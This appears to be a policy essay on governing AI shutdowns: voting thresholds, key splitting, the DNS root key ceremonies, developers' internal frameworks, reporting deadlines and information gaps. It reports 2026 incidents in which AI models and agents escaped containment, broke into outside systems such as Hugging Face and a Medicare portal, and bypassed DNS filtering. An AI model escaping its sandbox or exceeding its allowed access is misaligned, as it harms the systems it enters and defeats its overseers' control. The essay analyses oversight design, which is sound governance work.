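
The argument for civilian control of nuclear weapons applies in part to AI shutdowns. A developer should not be able to decide alone whether a whole country's hospitals lose a service, and an elected government can answer to the public for that decision. But it would be absurd to let only the president order a halt, since companies stop their own products all the time. The government needs control over orders that compel other people to stop. As with nuclear weapons, the argument supports giving the decision to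 someone accountable, but not necessarily to one person.

The nuclear model fits an AI shutdown worst in how the order is carried out. Soldiers train for launches, share a system of codes, and face prison, or even death in wartime, if they disobey a lawful order. The people who would shut down AI systems work for private companies, which can consult lawyers and go to court. Two of a squadron's five crews can launch all its missiles, but a society-wide shutdown may need nearly every operator to cooperate, because one that refuses can leave copies of the system running.

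A company may also have better reasons to object than a missile crew, which knows almost nothing about why it received an order. Anthropic, for instance, could check the government's concerns about Fable 5 by testing other models.

For these reasons, Betts and Waxman's point about obedience may be even more relevant to AI than to nuclear weapons. If the attorney general had certified the June order, Anthropic would have had less reason to doubt that it was lawful. A certificate could also reassure a cloud company that feared customer lawsuits. An extra approval might take an hour to obtain but save days of argument with the companies that have to comply.

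The codes that authenticate a launch order could be used for a shutdown order almost unchanged, since a data-centre manager also needs proof that an order is genuine. Permissive action links, which keep a nuclear weapon inactive until somebody enables it, do not suit an AI service that normally runs until somebody stops it. A closer equivalent would be a system that stopped unless an official kept renewing its permission to run. The official would then have power over the service every day, not only in an emergency, and a lost code or failed connection could accidentally shut down a hospital's software.

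Prepared options would also be useful. Officials could work out with companies how to halt one agent, one model or a whole group of services, and which hospitals and utilities they would have to warn. Lawyers could review each plan without the pressure of an emergency. Somebody would have to update the plans, as Strategic Command's planners do when Russia dismantles a missile silo, but much more often, because AI companies frequently change their models and suppliers.

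## How many people should have to agree

If one person should not be able to order a wide shutdown alone, the law has to set how many people must agree. Under a k-of-n rule, an order is valid when at least k of n named people approve it. Sole authority is one-of-one, and the missile squadron in which any two of five crews can launch is two-of-five. A higher k prevents more mistaken shutdowns but makes the panel more likely to leave a dangerous system running.

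### The formula and a worked example

Suppose that each of n officials approves a particular halt with probability p, and that they judge independently. The probability that at least k of them approve is

H = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j officials out of n. With two-of-three, there are three ways for exactly two officials to approve and one way for all three, so the formula becomes 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

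Suppose three officials each approve a needed halt with probability 0.9 and an unneeded one with probability 0.1. Suppose also that 1 alarm in 100 is real and a false halt causes a loss of 10 units. The last two columns of the table give the average loss per alarm for two different sizes of loss from a missed emergency.

| Rule | Chance of approving a needed halt | Chance of approving an unneeded halt | Average cost if a missed emergency costs 1,000 | Average cost if it costs 100,000 |
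|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-of-three | 0.999 | 0.271 | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| Two-of-three | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.56 | 28.28 |
| Three-of-three | 0.729 | 0.001 | 2.72 | 271.01 |

If a missed emergency means a loss of 1,000, then under two-of-three, missed emergencies add 0.01 × 0.028 × 1,000 = 0.28 to the expected loss, and false halts add 0.99 × 0.028 × 10, which is also about 0.28. Two-of-three is clearly best in this case. If a missed emergency means a loss of 100,000, one-of-three is best, even though it would stop a harmless system in 27 per cent of false alarms.

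With these error rates, the best voting rule depends on how many times worse a missed emergency is than a false halt. Unanimity is best only if a missed emergency is less than 11 times worse. Requiring two of three officials to agree is best from there up to about 890 times, and requiring just one is best up to about 72,000 times. Beyond that, officials should halt the system on every alarm without voting.

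Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and the error rates are invented. But the ranges are wide, so a legislature could choose sensibly with only a rough estimate of the harms. It would need to revise that estimate as people came to depend on AI. If a false halt did 1,000 units of harm because hospitals stopped working, a two-of-three rule would again be best for the 100,000-unit emergency.

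Past incidents may understate the harm a missed emergency could do. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 705 attacks on blockchain systems, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and found that rare catastrophes accounted for most of the risk. If AI emergencies follow a similar pattern, the average harm over a few quiet years will be too low an estimate, which is a reason to prefer a smaller k, the number of people who must agree.

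### Officials who cannot be reached

The example assumes that every official can be reached. If each is reachable only 80 per cent of the time, the chance that each approves a needed halt falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Under a two-of-three rule, the probability of approving a needed halt then falls from 0.97 to 0.81. Under a three-of-three rule it is only 0.37, which would make that rule too unreliable for an emergency.

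Adding people without requiring more of them to agree solves most of this problem. A two-of-five rule approves 98 per cent of needed halts even if each person can be reached only 80 per cent of the time, although it also approves 5 per cent of unneeded ones. Each of the three officials could instead have a deputy who is just as easy to reach. With deputies, the group would approve 95 per cent of needed halts and less than 3 per cent of unneeded ones.

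Both remedies work only if the absences are unrelated. An AI agent that disrupted a phone network could cut off every official and deputy at once, so the panel would need a second way to communicate.

### Officials who read the same report

Independent judgement is harder to secure than availability. If all three officials follow the same report without checking it, they will always vote the same way. If the report is wrong one time in ten, the panel will be too, whether the rule is one-of-three or three-of-three. Even if they follow the same report only half the time and judge independently otherwise, a two-of-three rule approves an unneeded halt with probability 0.064, more than double the original figure.

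In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority of competent, independent jurors becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the independence assumption fails in arguably every courtroom and in many expert panels, because the members all see the same evidence. Adding members can correct individual misreadings of that evidence, but the majority can still be wrong if the evidence itself is misleading.

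Copying also makes a panel less reliable. Suppose each official would be right 90 per cent of the time on their own, but defers to the same respected colleague more than about 44 per cent of the time. When that colleague is wrong, the majority of even a very large panel will usually be wrong too.

In June, agreement among ten officials would have added little to one official's judgment if all of them had read only Amazon's report on Fable 5. Testing whether GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities would have helped more than several extra signatures. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) shows that what counts as independence depends on how people interact and form their opinions, including what evidence they share. A shutdown law could therefore require the approving officials to use different sources and to record their votes before they discuss the decision.

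### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists have studied the same trade-off in companies. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) examined how an organisation's structure combines the errors people make when they reject good projects or accept bad ones. At one extreme is a hierarchy, where a project moves up a level only if the level below approves it, so everyone must agree (n-of-n). At the other is a polyarchy, where one approval is enough (one-of-n), and a project that one unit rejects can still go to another.

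Either structure can arise by accident. If a law gives the decision to one secretary, but an analyst must first convince a director, who must then convince the secretary, the result is in effect a three-of-three rule. At the error rates above, it would miss 27 per cent of real emergencies. Amazon's chief executive avoided such intermediaries in June by taking his warning directly to a cabinet member. A polyarchy arises if many governments can each order a halt that takes effect everywhere. If ten states had this power and each approved 10 per cent of unneeded halts, at least one would approve a given unneeded halt 65 per cent of the time.

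Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the theory to committees requiring any number of approvals, k. For shutdowns, their measure β is the expected loss from halting on false alarms divided by the expected loss from ignoring real ones. In the worked example, β is (0.99 × 10) / (0.01 × 1,000), or 0.99. When officials are equally prone to both kinds of error and β is 1, a simple majority is best, which is why two-of-three did so well. A lower β favours a smaller k. Sah and Stiglitz also show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number should grow more slowly than the committee.

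In their analysis of delay, which matters more in an emergency, a committee whose members all evaluate a project at once loses the least time, and a hierarchy loses the most. If each official needs 20 minutes, asking three in turn takes an hour. A shutdown procedure should therefore alert all the officials at once and take effect as soon as enough of them have approved.

The theory assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and differs only in judgement, so it does not cover an official who withholds approval to win a concession or who has taken a bribe.

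### Splitting a key

Cryptographers design for people who distrust each other. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. Someone picks a random line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives three people one point each, (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any value at x = 0. To require k people instead of two, the scheme replaces the line with a curve that k points determine. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number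 so that fewer than k points reveal nothing.

Shamir gives the example of a company that requires three signatures on each cheque. Each executive carries a card with one piece of the signing key, and a device accepts any three cards, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. The pieces can also be distributed unequally. If the president has three pieces, each vice-president two and each other executive one, the president can sign alone. Shamir warns that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. If a decision needs the agreement of any k of n members, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block it.

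Officials can authorize a shutdown without a shared secret. Each signs the order with their own key, and the recipient's software counts the signatures. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes such a system for halting AI agents. Its tests used three people's keys and 1,000 orders in each of seven scenarios. The software rejected every order with too few signatures and detected attempts to count one key twice. These results show that a program can reliably enforce the required number of signatures, but they don't measure whether the signers' decision is right.

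Key-splitting is more useful for preventing a restart than for forcing a shutdown, because signatures can't make a machine stop. If a company encrypted the halted model's weights and split the key among five people, nobody could run the model from those files until enough of them agreed. This would fail if another usable copy existed.

Chips could apply the same idea while a system is running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that processors might require several independent parties to agree before anyone can use them. If the parties also had to keep renewing this permission, as in some proposals that Perez describes, the rule for renewal would determine who could stop the chips. If four of five parties had to agree to each renewal, any two could stop the chips by refusing. The chips would also stop if two parties failed to renew because they were asleep or ill.

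### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numeric addresses that computers use, has relied since 2010 on a k-of-n system that depends on renewal. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the answers, and these signatures ultimately depend on one root key. ICANN, a non-profit that coordinates internet names, looks after this key through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions.

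IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware that holds the root zone key. Each of the two secure sites, in California and Virginia, has its own seven officers. Another seven people hold pieces of a master key for restoring backups, and five of them are needed to rebuild it. The officers' cards can all have the same published PIN, 11223344, because the protection comes from the locked boxes that hold the cards and the people who must be present.

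Four times a year, officers meet at a public ceremony where staff generate three months of signatures. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would eventually expire.

The system had two serious problems in 2020. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony, staff found a fault in the lock of a safe that held essential equipment (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). The officers were available, but having several of them did not help because they all depended on that safe. The ceremony took place four days late. A later IANA review (2020) lists a concern that officers might have to fly home before the work was finished.

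Then the pandemic kept officers from travelling. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that spreading the officers around the world normally reduces risk but here made the ceremony harder to hold. Four officers sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who stood in for them in April while the officers watched remotely. The staff generated nine months of signatures so that no other ceremony would be needed that year.

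ICANN had also considered drilling open the deposit boxes. On a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the cards without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. The operator could physically bypass the three-of-seven rule by drilling, but the need for board approval and the public's ability to watch the ceremony online restrained it.

The arrangement has survived, and ICANN switched to a new root key on schedule on 11 October 2026, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). But the arrangement is better evidence about keeping keys safe than about making decisions, since the officers check that staff follow a script and do not have to judge whether a system is dangerous. It is also slow. The policy requires only that ICANN's affiliate be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which might suit a restart but would be far too late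 for a halt.

### Few to stop, more to restart

A law can require more people to agree to restart a system than to stop it. The argument for this is that a short mistaken halt is usually easier to repair than the harm from a dangerous system, so the system should stay off when there is doubt.

The worked example supports requiring more agreement to restart a system than to halt it. Suppose a missed emergency does 100,000 units of harm and any one of three officials can order a halt. This rule produces so many false halts that only about 1 in 28 halted systems is dangerous. The officials then examine fresh evidence, and each approves the restart of a safe system with probability 0.9 and of a dangerous one with probability 0.1. If restarting a dangerous system does 100,000 units of harm and leaving a safe one off does 10, unanimity is the best restart rule. Unanimity is also the best restart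 rule for the 1,000-unit emergency, in which two of the three officials would have had to agree to the halt.

However, the harm from leaving a safe system off grows with time. In the 100,000-unit case, two-of-three becomes the better restart rule once that harm passes about 410 units. A legislature could lower the restart threshold as a halt goes on, especially for systems that hospitals need.

Blockchain companies have used both small groups and wider votes to respond to emergencies. After a theft from the Cetus exchange in May 2025, a small body froze $162 million in stolen assets on the Sui blockchain, and a vote with 90.9 per cent support later authorised their recovery. Elem and Talmon argue that a few keyholders can act faster than a full vote can be held, and they found that the time to contain an attack varied systematically with who could trigger the response.

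*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) builds the asymmetry into a mathematical model in which the people an AI agent affects spend tokens for or against letting it run. The agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue. When support falls between the two margins, a running agent keeps running and a stopped one stays off, so the agent doesn't switch on and off with each small change of opinion. The model excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, so it supports the rule more for ordinary disputes than for emergencies.

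### Extortion and sabotage

A shutdown power that one official can use alone is easy to abuse. An official who could halt a country's hospital software could demand money or a political favour for not doing so, and a hacker would need to steal only one official's credentials. If each of five officials has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised is 4.9 per cent, while the chance that at least two are is about 0.1 per cent. Requiring two of the five to agree, instead of one, therefore makes this kind of sabotage about fifty times less likely.

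If one vote is enough to stop the system, requiring unanimity to restart it lets a single dishonest member both shut it down and keep it off. To withstand f dishonest members, a panel of n members should require at least f + 1 votes to stop the system and at most n − f to restart it.

A panel of five that needs two votes to stop and four to restart meets both conditions when there is one saboteur. If the original error rates hold and everyone can be reached, it is also more accurate than the three-person panel. It stops a dangerous system with probability 0.9995, compared with 0.999 when any one of three members can order a stop, and it stops a harmless system with probability 0.08, compared with 0.27. It restarts a safe system with probability 0.92, compared with 0.73 when all three members must agree, and is less likely to restart a dangerous one.

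An attack could still spread before a second official answers. One official could therefore be allowed to order a narrow halt, such as stopping a single agent, that would expire after perhaps 24 hours unless a second official approved it. The first official should not be able to renew it alone on the same evidence. Narrow halts can be effective. Elem and Talmon found that measures against particular accounts or functions contained blockchain attacks at least as successfully as broader ones, and slightly faster at the median. But losing a hospital's ordering system for 24 hours could still kill someone, so the law should require two officials to approve a halt to critical services before it begins.

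The objection from extortion therefore defeats a rule that lets any one official stop everything, but leaves the asymmetry intact.

### Who should hold the votes

The number of people who must agree is misleading if one person controls several of them. Requiring all three officials named in the AI Kill Switch Act to agree would be little protection against a president who can dismiss them. The same problem would arise if several states held keys and one government could pressure the others.

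A useful panel also needs members who know different things. One could come from the government's AI testing center and another from a health or energy department, which would be the first to see the damage from a halt. Members the president could not dismiss would make the panel more independent, but the US Constitution limits how much executive power Congress can give them.

Developers are a harder case because they know the most and lose money from a halt, while their competitors may gain from one. For the root key, IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* bars anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, which also helps run the root, from serving. That exclusion does little harm when the officers' job is to watch a procedure, but a shutdown panel without any developers would lack expertise it needs. The system's developer should therefore have to give evidence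 quickly but have no vote on a compulsory halt. It can still stop its own service without asking the panel.

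## What AI developers can halt and what only they know

A developer can stop its own model without asking a court or a panel of officials. OpenAI halted much of its research this way twice between August and October 2026. The developer also holds most of the evidence about whether a halt is needed, so a government that wanted to overrule it would often depend on what the company had chosen to disclose.

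### Who decides inside the companies

OpenAI's main rules are in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on the most dangerous abilities a model might have. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a model's release, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025.

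The framework promises that if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) points out that this commitment is voluntary. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September and described safeguards for releasing the model. Between those dates, OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter security and put many other jobs on hold. The company may well have kept its promise, but nobody outside it had to agree that the safeguards were good enough.

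A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, deals with models covered by the EU's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach and can go beyond what the law requires.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who report it to the board and to a trust that elects some of the directors. In February 2026 the company dropped its earlier promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind, partly because competitors would continue training. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to an "appropriate corporate governance body", such as one of its internal safety councils. That phrase doesn't identify anyone an official could call for a decision at night.

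These bodies decide on releases and large training runs. In an emergency, the staff on call decide. At OpenAI, those staff work under the 30-minute rule for alerts.

### The August and September pauses

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Engineers then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards.

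The new safeguards use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20 per cent as much as the activity being monitored.

A second escape followed on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the Domain Name System filtering and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a question. The training process already penalised this kind of escape, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

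TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. By 24 October it had restarted training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It did not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a fresh run instead. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models stayed online during the pauses. The pauses show that OpenAI will give up research time after an accident, but they are little evidence of how quickly it would withdraw a product that customers pay for.

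### A stop within 35 seconds

In November the company described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The process, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out in more detail, has four steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
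2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks to run the model, the software that performs inference checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has withdrawn the permission, the software refuses the request.

The stop can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

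If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it is working again. An intruder therefore cannot keep a rogue job running by disabling the off-switch. But a fault could also halt every frontier research job at once, which a laboratory can tolerate but a hospital could not. Control Room does not cover the models customers use, for which OpenAI has a separate process.

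### May a machine hold the authority?

OpenAI's monitoring models can now pause some jobs without waiting for a person. A job also stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

People at OpenAI still hold the authority to order a halt. They chose the monitor, decided what it should look for and can change its instructions. They have authorised a halt in advance, much as Eisenhower authorised the use of nuclear weapons in advance, and they remain responsible for the result.

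However, a monitoring model has more discretion than an ordinary circuit breaker. A stock exchange halts trading when prices fall by a published percentage, and anyone can check the figure afterwards. A monitoring model assesses whether another model's behaviour looks suspicious, and its engineers may be unable to explain a mistake. The monitoring model may also be misled. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

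The argument for stopping runs automatically is speed. In September, a person knew about the escape within 18 minutes, but the run continued for hours. The incident also supports keeping people involved, because the automatic stop failed and the manual one worked.

Whether a machine should be able to start a halt depends mainly on how much harm a false alarm would do. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops one harmless job in a thousand. In a laboratory with 10,000 jobs a day, engineers would have to restart ten of them, which is a nuisance. If the same monitor watched 10,000 clinics that relied on AI, ten clinics a day would lose the service for no reason.

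A developer can reasonably let a machine start a short halt of the developer's own research jobs if a person reviews it soon afterwards. An order that binds other companies needs an official who can give reasons and answer for them in court. People should also decide whether to restart, since that decision is rarely too urgent for a person to make.

### The case for leaving the decision to developers

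People who would leave the shutdown decision to developers can argue that developers act faster than governments, know more about their models and can stop them more precisely.

**Speed.** A developer can carry out a halt faster than a government can write an order, but it is only sometimes faster at deciding to halt. Control Room can do it in seconds, whereas in June the Commerce Department and Anthropic spent most of a day on the telephone. However, OpenAI took four days to trace the July intrusion to its own agents, and Anthropic spent that Friday in June arguing that no halt was necessary.

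Developers know how they trained a model, which tests it failed and which customers use it. Their knowledge of what the model is doing at a given moment is less reliable. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and before that incident OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training run that used tools. What developers know is a reason to require them to provide evidence quickly, but not a reason to let them weigh it alone, because other people better understand the harm to hospitals or power grids.

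**Precision** is the most convincing of the three. A developer can end one job or close one account and leave everything else running. OpenAI halted its most capable research models in September without interrupting ChatGPT, while the June order, which was about foreign access, took two models away from everybody. Still, a government can get much of this precision by ordering a result and letting the company choose how to achieve it. An order might require that a certain agent lose access to hospital systems within an hour.

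The commercial motive to delay works against all three, because a developer pays for a halt, while other people suffer most of the harm if it does not act. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost its developer $50 million, and that keeping it online carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident costing society $2 billion. The expected harm is $200 million, so the halt is worthwhile. But if courts would make the developer pay only $200 million after an accident, its expected loss is $20 million, and it expects to save money by waiting.

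Higher liability would reduce this gap, though not for an accident so large that it bankrupted the company. A halt also lets competitors catch up. In a proposal for shared rules, OpenAI said that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and that its own pause had hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI (2026)*). In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Both companies were then preparing to go public, which made any delay more expensive.

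Despite this motive, OpenAI paused twice, and by late September Anthropic had suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报. But both companies acted after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A developer with a worrying test result that nobody else knows about is under much less pressure to act.

Because developers know their own systems and can act quickly and precisely, they should keep the right to stop those systems at any time, for any reason. These advantages do not justify refusing when somebody else has grounds for a halt. OpenAI has accepted that development may need to slow or stop under internationally agreed rules. It also says it will work with other companies on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

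### What governments cannot see

The information gap is the difference between what a developer can observe about its AI systems and what a government can. It has three main parts:

- **Internal models.** Developers train and use models for weeks or months before releasing them. Officials may not know that a model exists.
- **Logs.** The records of what a model wrote and did are on the developer's servers, or on those of a customer.
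- **Incidents.** A developer may discover that its model has entered somebody else's system when the victim has noticed nothing.

Between July and August, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three in which its models had reached real systems. 北京商报 reports that two of the affected companies learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them.

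Australia's government had a similar experience with OpenAI. In June an agent got around the restrictions on an online portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not notify the authorities until September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

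If the agent had damaged the portal, Australian officials would have spent at least two months looking for a human hacker. They could not have asked OpenAI to stop the agent, or checked whether other agents were doing the same thing elsewhere, because they did not know that an AI agent was involved. Even a carefully designed rule about who may order a halt only works if those officials know there is something to stop.

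### How soon developers must report

Several laws and proposals set deadlines for telling a government about serious incidents.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
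| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Bill in Congress |

The European code has the most sensible structure because its reporting deadline is shortest where a halt may be most urgent. Fifteen days is adequate for learning from an accident, but too long for deciding whether to stop an agent that can spread in hours. California's 24-hour rule partly solves this problem, but it depends on the company recognising that someone's life is at risk.

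None of these deadlines would necessarily have brought the Medicare breach to light sooner. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that bypassed the restrictions on a statistics portal would probably not qualify. The European category for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better, but the report would have gone to Brussels. Reports under the other rules go to authorities in California, New York or Washington, so Australian officials would have had to rely on someone there to tell them.

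A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident gives a careless company more time than a careful one, because the careless company discovers less. A legislature could deal with this by requiring developers to keep complete logs and search them regularly. It could also require them to notify the victim directly, whatever country the victim is in.

### When silence gives bad news away

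Economic theory suggests that governments might learn the truth even without a reporting law. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality may be unable to hide bad quality by keeping quiet, because buyers will ask why the seller hasn't offered the proof.

The same reasoning can apply to AI developers. Suppose five companies each test a model for danger and get scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, where 100 is the most dangerous. Officials know the five scores but not which company has which. A company may publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot forge one. Officials restrict each model according to how dangerous they believe it is, and they assume that a silent company has the average score of all those still silent.

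| Scores of the silent companies | Score officials assume | Companies that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | Those with 0 and 25 |
| 50, 75, 100 | 75 | The one with 50 |
| 75, 100 | 87.5 | The one with 75 |
| 100 | 100 | None |

The two safest companies publish first, because officials would otherwise treat them as more dangerous than they are. That raises the average danger among the companies that haven't published, which gives the next safest one a reason to publish. Eventually only the developer of the most dangerous model is silent, so officials can infer which model is the most dangerous.

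The process works only if officials can check the claims. If companies could announce any score, all five would announce zero, so officials would learn nothing and have to keep assuming 50 for everyone. A developer's assurance that its model is safe is weak evidence unless someone else can examine the tests.

The reasoning also fails when officials do not know whether a company has any evidence. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Suppose each company has only an even chance of having run the test, and a company without a result cannot prove that it has none. Silence might now mean bad news or no news. Companies with scores of 75 and 100 can hide among those that ran no test, and officials who reason correctly will assume a score of about 61 for every silent company:

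(0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.1 × 100) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 60.7

In this formula, 0.5 is the chance that a company ran no test, in which case its expected score is 50. Each 0.1 is the chance that it ran the test and got one of the two worst scores. A company with a score of 50 would still publish, because 50 is better than 61, but the two most dangerous models would look safer than they are.

The Medicare breach was this second kind of failure. Australian officials could not conclude anything from OpenAI's silence in July and August, because they had no reason to think the company had anything to tell them.

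Officials may be unable to act on a developer's silence even when it is suspicious. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company's failure to publish a test would not count as a covered incident. A law could make silence more informative by requiring every developer to run certain tests and record the results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a step in this direction, requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If governments adopted the idea, officials could draw conclusions from a missing document.

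### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Independent evaluators can check a developer's claims. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would work inside the company to examine its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring systems. The protocols provide for a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a way to resolve disputes.

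Outsiders have already reported AI activity that a developer had not announced. In September Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no evidence that its website or databases were affected. Such reports are hard to verify without the developer's logs, which an evaluator inside the company might have been able to check.

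But OpenAI invited the four organisations and could decline to renew the arrangement, so any that hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Amodei's November plan would legally require evaluators inside laboratories, which would remove part of this pressure if someone other than the developer also chose and paid them.

For a shutdown, evaluators would need permission to call a government official as soon as they see a serious danger, which ordinary research access does not include. Publication rules that give the company time to respond are reasonable for a research report, but they would be dangerous for a warning about an agent that had just escaped.

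### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees usually know about a problem before any evaluator does, and a dispute at OpenAI showed how uncertain their position can be. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the newspaper said they were dismissed over an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

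On 8 October, the three sent an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They denied mishandling sensitive information. They feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

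Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its short-term interests, Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

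OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations more precisely.

Either account could be right, or both could be partly right. A company has good reasons to control information about its security, since a description of a gap in its defences could help an attacker or a rival. But whoever was right about the three researchers, employees who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably have fewer of them. OpenAI did admit METR and the other evaluators five weeks later, so it kept at least that promise.

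Existing whistleblower law would not clearly have helped. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate it. Private evaluators such as METR are not among the listed recipients. Legislators could add government-approved evaluators, and companies could agree in writing at the start of each investigation what employees may tell the evaluator. Protection after a dismissal is also slow, because a lawsuit takes months. In an emergency, a confidential telephone line to an official who can demand the relevant logs the same day would be more useful.

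### Governments that can test for themselves

Governments can reduce their dependence on developers by running their own tests. A capable testing center could repeat a company's experiment to check whether the company reported the result fairly. It could also try the same task on other models, as Anthropic did in June to argue that its model's abilities were commonplace. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but it is tiny compared with the companies it examines.

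Officials cannot learn what a particular copy of a model has done by testing the model, because tests show only what it can do under test conditions. Even the most skilled examiners would not have uncovered the Medicare breach by examining OpenAI's released models. To find an incident like that, officials would need a legal right to see the developer's logs and enough people who know how to read them.

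## Cloud companies, chipmakers and utilities

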